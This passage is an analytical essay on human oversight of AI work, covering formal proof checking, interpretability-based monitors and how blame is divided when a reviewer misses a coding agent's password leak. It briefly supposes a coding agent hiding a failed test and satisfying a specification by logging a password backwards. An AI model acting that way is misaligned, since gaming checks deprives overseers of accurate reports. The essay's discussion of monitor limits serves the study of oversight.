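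Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result covers all possible texts, so it is little help in estimating how often translation fails in practice. Their examples of actual mismatches are more useful for that.

### Certain but not yet understood

Mathematicians have always relied on results they haven't checked themselves. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls this a "trust bottleneck", because no researcher can verify every result, and presents Lean as a way around it. Hales says he values mathematics for its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". On this view, a proof that nobody has understood can still provide much of what people need from it.

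Others treat such a proof as unfinished. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reports that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion". On Mathstodon, a social network for mathematicians, theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted a commentator who found most of the papers hard to read even for experts. The commentator expects people eventually to read and understand the proofs, fix them if necessary, and write enlightening versions, but warns that each step will take time.

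In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and five other specialists in formal proof welcome AI's help but are deeply concerned about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think that the project could greatly expand mathematical exploration if done well, but that doing it badly would at best waste resources and would more likely do lasting damage.

An overseer who doesn't understand why a result holds needs a new proof whenever an assumption changes, because a formal proof covers only the statement it proves.

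The same applies to software. A coding agent could supply a formal proof that its program never writes a customer's password to a log, and a reviewer could rely on this without reading the program's 20,000 lines. But if the specification forbids only the password itself, the program could log the password backwards and still satisfy it. The reviewer has to notice this gap in the specification, because the kernel only checks that the proof is valid.

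### Translating a model's internal activity

Some overseers want to check the AI system itself as well as its work. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult to produce, but that translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic now runs monitors based on such tools in production, but the team doesn't yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

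A translation like this looks easier to use than a formal proof, but it is harder to check. A reviewer might read that a coding agent was "hiding a failed test", which needs no training in logic to understand. A Lean user who doubts a proof can run the kernel, but no small program can confirm that a translation matches the activity, and mathematicians can't write down what a correct match would be.

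Researchers can still estimate how often the translations are right, for instance by training a model to have a secret and counting how often the tool reveals it. But in Zhang and colleagues' terms, this gives an average over the models tested and no upper limit on *q*. A new model might represent its secrets differently, and the error rate could rise without any sign in the text.

These tools are better suited to raising suspicions than to settling them. If a translation suggests that an agent hid a failed test, the reviewer can run the test. But when a translation contains nothing suspicious, or a critic flags no problems, the reviewer has no specific problem to check.

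### What overseers can check this way

A reliable check needs a claim that is clearly true or false and a test that a false claim is unlikely to pass. Zhang and colleagues exclude people's preferences, creative work and contested judgements, as well as claims whose evidence is unavailable. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. No general method can settle such claims, although a formal proof can settle particular cases.

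| Work under review | What a check can establish | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Theorem with a formal proof | The formal statement is true | Whether it says what people meant |
| Large calculation | The result is right, with a known risk of error | Whether it was the right thing to calculate |
| Timetable | It meets every requirement on the list | Whether the list is complete |
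| Code with a formal proof | It meets the specification | Whether the specification rules out the harm |
| Code with tests | It worked on the inputs tested | What it does with other inputs |
| Request to delete a database | A recent backup exists | Whether anyone still needs the data |
| Advice on a moral dilemma | Any quotations are genuine | Almost everything |
| An AI system's intentions | Nothing with a known error rate | Whether the available signs are convincing |

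Much of what overseers do falls in the lower half of the table. A company can move some of it to the upper half by asking for work in a form that can be checked, for example by requiring coding agents to prove that passwords never leave one part of the program. Someone who knows the company's systems then has to write that requirement, because it depends on where passwords go and what an attacker could do with half a password.

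## Who answers when an assisted overseer misses an error

Suppose nobody thinks to write that requirement. An AI agent submits 20,000 lines of code, and an AI critic that the company bought from another firm reads all of them and reports no problems. The human reviewer has half an hour, reads the login code, finds nothing wrong with it and approves the change. A line they never reached writes customers' passwords to a log, and six months later the log leaks. The company's records name only one person, the reviewer who approved the change.

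People who ask whether the reviewer is responsible may be asking who should explain what happened, who has to compensate the customers, or whether the reviewer deserves blame. An employer often has to pay for an employee's mistake even if the employee did nothing blameworthy. Blame is harder to settle, because it depends on what the reviewer knew and could have done.

### Control and knowledge

According to *Don't blame me* (2026), moral responsibility typically requires that a person's actions led to the outcome and that the person understood the situation well enough. In its experiment about a drone crash, people without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker link between themselves and the crash than people who had a choice. These results show how responsible people feel, which can differ from how responsible they are.

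An AI critic can weaken both conditions while the reviewer's name stays on the decision. The reviewer may still reject any change, but rejecting one that the critic has passed means admitting to a manager that they distrust a tool that read every line. The critic's all-clear also removes the most obvious reason to look further. But a critic can also increase the reviewer's responsibility. If it had flagged the line with the passwords and the reviewer had ignored the flag, the reviewer would be more to blame than if they had worked alone.

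Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, build a definition of good oversight on these ideas. An overseer is effective if they meet four conditions:

- **Causal power:** they can change what the system does, or at least what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** they know enough to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control:** they can decide on an action and carry it out. Someone who is badly short of sleep may be unable to, and so may someone whose job is so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
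- **Fitting intentions:** they want to reduce the risk, and no conflicting interest gets in the way.

What Sterz and colleagues call pseudo-options, such as a stop button that doesn't work, don't give an overseer causal power. An unattractive option is still a real one. A reviewer who dreads the conversation with the manager can still reject a change, unless the manager always reverses the reviewer's rejections.

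On this account, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible, and an effective overseer is a responsible person who also has fitting intentions. If a reviewer with fitting intentions was ineffective, they must have lacked some condition for responsibility. An employer therefore can't consistently say that a conscientious reviewer was responsible for catching the leak and also that the review process gave them no realistic way to catch it.

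Read literally, the definition also excuses a lazy reviewer who approves the change without opening it, because that reviewer doesn't know about the leak and so lacks epistemic access. The usual answer is that the lazy reviewer is to blame for an earlier choice not to read the code, when they could have read it and knew that reading it was their job. The reviewer with half an hour made no such choice about most of the 20,000 lines.

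### When no one seems to qualify

If the reviewer couldn't have found the leak, blame might fall on someone else, but everyone else may have an excuse too. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that machines that learn make this a general problem. Normally, the operator or the manufacturer answers for what a machine does, because one of them can predict and control it. A machine that learns from experience may act on rules that neither of them wrote or could have foreseen, so blaming either would be unfair, and there is no one else to blame.

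The argument that an agent's unpredictability excuses the company works better for single errors than for error rates. Nobody at the company could have foreseen that this agent would log passwords on this line. But if the company knows that one in ten approved changes is faulty, it can foresee that some faulty code will reach customers. The agent's unpredictability then doesn't excuse the people who accepted that error rate and kept releasing code.

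In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a way to prevent such gaps. They think people have meaningful control over a system if it meets two conditions. The first, tracking, is that the system's behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, so that a coding agent would stop logging passwords if secrecy required it. The second, tracing, is that at least one person involved in designing or operating the system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects.

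Having a person press the final button satisfies neither condition by itself. The person who satisfies tracing could instead be an engineer who tested the critic, knows what it tends to miss, and agreed to answer for using it. This standard is useful for designing oversight but less useful after an accident. If the company never gave anyone that role, the theory identifies what was missing but doesn't settle how to divide the blame.

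### Flight 447

In practice, people usually blame someone even when it is unclear who is responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control. Elish compares this operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

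One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris, killing all 228 people on board. About an hour and a half into the flight, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without airspeed readings, so control passed to the pilots, and the computer stopped protecting the plane against stalls.

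One of the junior pilots pulled the nose up, probably in panic, and a recorded voice announced a stall. The remedy for a stall is to point the nose down, and Elish accepts that the pilots should have had the knowledge and time to do it. But the plane's design made their situation more confusing. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing, and at one point one pushed forward while the other pulled back. The stall warning stopped when the wings met the air at an angle so extreme that the computer treated the reading as invalid. Each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the warning started again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

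French investigators listed several causes, including how the system gave feedback and the crew's training. American news reports focused on the pilots. A CNN story mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had recognised the problem with the tubes and was starting to replace them, though not yet on this plane.

Elish traces part of this to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard, the autopilot on Flight 447 hadn't failed, so the only part of the system that could have failed was the pilot. A company that sells an AI critic as an aid to human review gets similar protection, because a human is supposed to catch whatever the critic misses.

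In May 2026 an appeal court in Paris convicted Air France and Airbus of involuntary manslaughter over the crash and held them, rather than the pilots, "solely and entirely responsible", according to AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026). Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash* reports that the court thought the companies could have prevented the crash by acting sooner on known risks, including icing and inadequate training. It fined each company the maximum of €225,000, just under €1,000 for each person who died. Airbus (2026) said it would appeal to the Court of Cassation, France's highest court for such cases.

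A lower court had acquitted Airbus and Air France in 2023. The court found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the crash, according to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026). Requiring a causal link protects an overseer who had no control, but it can also let companies escape blame.

The convictions show that a moral crumple zone doesn't always protect others from liability. This doesn't contradict Elish's argument, which is about public perceptions of blame, not legal liability. She also describes a case where the operators escaped blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and patients sued the manufacturer. The public heard about the accidents nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer.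 Elish expects crumple zones to form mainly when an accident gets immediate publicity. In the password leak, the reviewer may or may not take the blame. The leak comes to light months after the approval, which gives investigators time to trace the fault, but they find the reviewer's name first.

### If the critic is part of the reviewer's thinking

If an AI critic can be part of a reviewer's thinking, as in the extended mind thesis, then the critic's miss looks like the reviewer's own. But people's own errors can be excusable. Twin Otto, whose notebook lists the wrong address, believes that address just as he would if he had misremembered it, and hardly anyone would blame him for going to the wrong street. Most people would blame a surgeon who relied on memory for which kidney to remove, because surgeons are supposed to check. Even if the error may be the reviewer's own, blame still depends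 on what the reviewer should have checked.

Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, ask the more basic question of whether an AI extender can change a person's standing as a moral agent. They assume that a moral agent can choose freely, can use moral reasons to decide what to do, and is motivated and able to act on that decision. They then imagine people who gain or lose one of these capacities through a device.

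Riku can't recognise other people's emotions, so he often upsets them. A smart helmet that reads faces and voices lets him take their feelings into account, and he becomes responsible for how he treats people in situations where he wasn't before. Jari buys a memory enhancer that sometimes gives him vivid memories of things that never happened. He starts to base moral decisions on them, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that the device has undermined his moral agency. A reviewer whose AI tool wrongly finds no errors is a little like Jari, since both may reason well from false information.

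Telakivi and colleagues suggest that the helmet is part of the moral agent, whereas Jari is a moral agent whose device obstructs him. Applying this distinction to single mistakes would be too convenient, because the reviewer could take credit for every fault the critic found and disown every fault it missed. Telakivi and colleagues could answer that they are discussing lasting capacities, not single mistakes, but then their argument doesn't cover most oversight failures, in which the overseer remains a moral agent throughout.

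The strongest reply comes from Clowes, Smart and Heersmink (2024), cited by Telakivi and colleagues. Clowes, Smart and Heersmink hold that the biggest questions about responsibility and manipulation stay the same whether a device counts as part of the person or only as an influence on them. This seems right for the password leak. Under either label, an investigator would have to ask what the reviewer knew about the critic and whether they had time to check its work. Telakivi and colleagues themselves say that what we can fairly demand of Jari depends on whether he chose the device and knew the risks. A reviewer may have had no say in using the critic.

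Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, defend a stricter view for research. They argue that researchers who outsource intellectual work to an AI enhancement are no less responsible for mistakes in the finished product. The group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility, but this need not reduce the researcher's own, just as two drivers who race each other can both be fully to blame for a crash.

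Gubka and colleagues present this as an argument against Coeckelbergh and Gunkel, who think that concerns about authorship obscure the ethical and social issues that AI outputs raise. That objection has some force for oversight, because once a company has established that the approval was the reviewer's, it may stop asking why it gave them half an hour to review 20,000 lines. Unlike some reviewers, researchers can usually choose their tools and delay publishing until they have checked the result. A reviewer who can do both is in a similar position to a researcher, but one who can do neither has a better excuse for missing an error.

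### Who was supposed to notice

The reviewer saw one change at a time, so they had little chance of noticing that the critic was bad at finding leaked passwords. Someone who tracked the critic's results over hundreds of changes might have noticed. Gaube and colleagues' framework assigns these jobs to separate layers of oversight. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs as they appear. Systemic oversight looks for patterns over many outputs and can lead to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts.

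Gaube and colleagues also break down what an overseer needs in each layer. The right information has to reach them, and they have to notice it and interpret it correctly. To intervene, they need the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at the time. An investigator could use this as a checklist for the password leak. The line was available to the reviewer, in a file they had no time to open. If they had seen it, they would probably have understood it. The failure was therefore in detection, and more security training would hardly have changed that.

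The framework includes a template for recording in advance who does what. When Gaube and colleagues filled it in for an AI hiring system, they found a risk that responsibility would diffuse between two designated overseers, meaning that each might leave a problem to the other. A reviewer and a team that monitors the critic could easily do the same.

Overseers also want a clear understanding of their role and responsibilities, which was one of the main requests from participants in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*. Faas and colleagues asked specialists in computer science and psychology to oversee an AI that graded tests. They had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Many tried to check every answer and found this frustrating and ineffective.

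Making overseers accountable can improve their attention, but Sterz and colleagues warn that it can also backfire. If overseers have to file a report whenever they overrule the AI, they may let a bad output through because they can't think of a good explanation for rejecting it.

### Article 14

European law will soon require some of these conditions. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as certain AI used in hiring, policing or medical devices. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. For some systems that identify people from biometric data such as faces, at least two competent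 people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

The Act names automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on a system's output. Warnings didn't stop Jain and colleagues' raters from over-relying on AI, and 20 hours of training didn't fully protect the doctors in Pakistan. A provider could therefore include a clear warning and still supply a system whose mistakes people accept. The Act also requires oversight to be effective, which is a more demanding requirement than awareness, and a regulator could reasonably ask for test results to show that it is met.

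Article 14 doesn't apply yet. It was due to cover many high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed it in July. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national authorities' procedures, which made compliance more burdensome than expected. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* explains that the postponement covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14. According to the law firm VdA, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

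The same regulation relaxed a separate duty to train staff. Companies no longer have to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. They now only have to take measures to support that knowledge. They must still provide capable overseers for high-risk systems, but an agent that writes ordinary business software generally wouldn't count as high-risk, so Article 14 wouldn't protect the reviewer or the customers whose passwords leaked.

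### Rules that make faulty systems acceptable

After examining 41 policy documents, Ben Green argued in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that requiring a human overseer could do harm. The policies assume that people can catch an algorithm's errors, but the evidence suggests that people often can't. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposedly watching it. Officials adopt systems they might otherwise have rejected, and when something goes wrong, they and the vendor can blame the overseer.

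Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they rely on it. He doesn't conclude that governments should let algorithms decide alone. Under his proposal, the company in the password leak could not have counted the reviewer as a safeguard until it had tested how many leaks reviewers find in half an hour.

Sterz and colleagues draw a more hopeful conclusion from the research. They point to studies in which operators did catch automated systems' errors, and to progress in understanding what helps people catch them. They also describe a design in which the machine proposes a set of answers that is guaranteed to include the right one with, say, 95% probability. If the set contains only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, this makes decisions more accurate.

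The design is a good answer to the objection that people and machines can't work well together, but a weaker answer to Green, because it improves accuracy by removing the person's power to correct some of the machine's mistakes. In up to 5% of cases, the right answer isn't in the set. A person who may choose only from the set will get those cases wrong, and nobody checks the cases the machine decides alone.

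Another reply is that Green's objection applies only to badly drafted oversight rules. A law that required evidence of effective oversight would meet most of his demands, and Article 14 could become such a law if regulators interpret "effectively" strictly. It is unclear whether they will, because the high-risk rules do not yet apply. Until then, Green's worry is well founded wherever an organisation counts a human signature as a safeguard without testing which errors the signer catches.

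### Dividing responsibility for the leak

The table applies these views to the reviewer, the employer, the company that made the critic and the developer of the model behind the coding agent. Elish's row is a prediction of who will get the blame, while the other rows are judgments about who deserves it.

| View | Reviewer | Employer | Maker of the critic | Developer of the agent's model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
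| Sterz and colleagues | Responsible only if they had a realistic chance of finding the leak | Responsible if it could have given more time and knew the risk | Responsible if it knew the critic missed such leaks and could have fixed this | Responsible if it knew the agent logged passwords and could have prevented it |
| Matthias | Not to blame for a leak they couldn't foresee | The same | The same | The same |
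| Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Responsible if they understood the AI's limits and accepted the role | At fault if nobody had that role | Should make the critic's limits understandable | Should make the agent's limits understandable |
| Elish | Likely to get too much blame | Likely to get too little | Likely to get too little | Likely to get too little |
| Critic as part of the reviewer's mind | The miss is theirs, but may be excusable | Answers for requiring the critic | Answers for what it built into someone's thinking | No change, since the agent is what the reviewer was judging |
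| Gubka and colleagues, applied to code | Responsible for the approval, with or without the critic | Outside the argument | May share responsibility | May share it if the company also outsourced work to the agent |
| Green | Poor protection, and a convenient scapegoat | Responsible for relying on a review it hadn't tested | Shouldn't be able to hide behind the reviewer | Shouldn't be able to hide behind the reviewer |

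On the facts so far, the employer seems most responsible. It set the half-hour limit, and it could have allowed more time and planted faults to find out how much its reviewers missed. The reviewer sensibly started with the login code, but might still deserve some blame for approving the rest without telling anyone they hadn't read it.

Additional facts could shift the blame. If the reviewer had a free afternoon but approved the change after two minutes, much of the blame would move to them. If the critic's maker knew from its own tests that the critic missed most leaked passwords but advertised it as a security tool, the maker would deserve a large share. And if the model's developer had updated the agent overnight without telling its customers, and the update made such leaks more common, even a careful employer might have had no warning.

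### What the records would have to show

Investigators could reconstruct what each pilot did on Flight 447 because they recovered the plane's flight recorders from the ocean in 2011. If a software company keeps only a name and a time for each approval, nobody can reconstruct the review. To divide the blame fairly, an investigator would need to answer at least these questions.

| Question | Records that would help |
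|---|---|
| Did the reviewer have a realistic chance of finding the leak? | The time available, the number of changes waiting, and which files the reviewer opened |
| What did the reviewer know? | Exactly what the screen showed, including the critic's verdict and any warning about its limits |
| Could the reviewer refuse? | Earlier rejections, and whether managers reversed them |
| What did the employer know? | Results from planted faults, complaints about workload, and the reasons for the time limit |
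| What did the critic's maker know? | Its test results for each kind of fault, reports from other customers, and its advertising |
| What did the model's developer know? | Its tests of the agent, and any notices it sent to customers |
| Had either AI system changed? | The version of each model in use, and the date of every update |

The company has to keep some of these records before the leak. The reviewer's memory of what they knew will be unreliable six months later. Approval fatigue, which bears on their self-control, leaves little trace unless the company tracks how much people approve and how quickly. Results from planted faults would show whether the reviewer was in a position to notice a failing critic.

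Causation is harder to establish because records can't show what would have happened in a longer review, but planted faults can give an estimate. Suppose reviewers with half an hour and an all-clear from the critic miss 80 of 100 planted leaks, while reviewers with three hours and no verdict miss 30. Even if all 30 were among the 80 that the shorter review missed, the longer review would have caught the other 50. So if this leak was like the planted ones, there is at least a 62.5% chance that the longer review would have caught it. That would be enough to show that the employer's choice more likely than not made the difference, but not to establish the indisputable link that the French court wanted.

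Detailed records may also make reviewers feel that the company is collecting evidence against them. A company that asks for a written reason only when a reviewer rejects a change makes approval the easier choice, as Sterz and colleagues warn. It could instead ask for one line with every decision, stating what the reviewer read and what they took on trust. For the password leak, the reviewer would have written that they had read the login code and relied on the critic for everything else. The employer would then have known how little of the code a person had read when deciding whether to release it.
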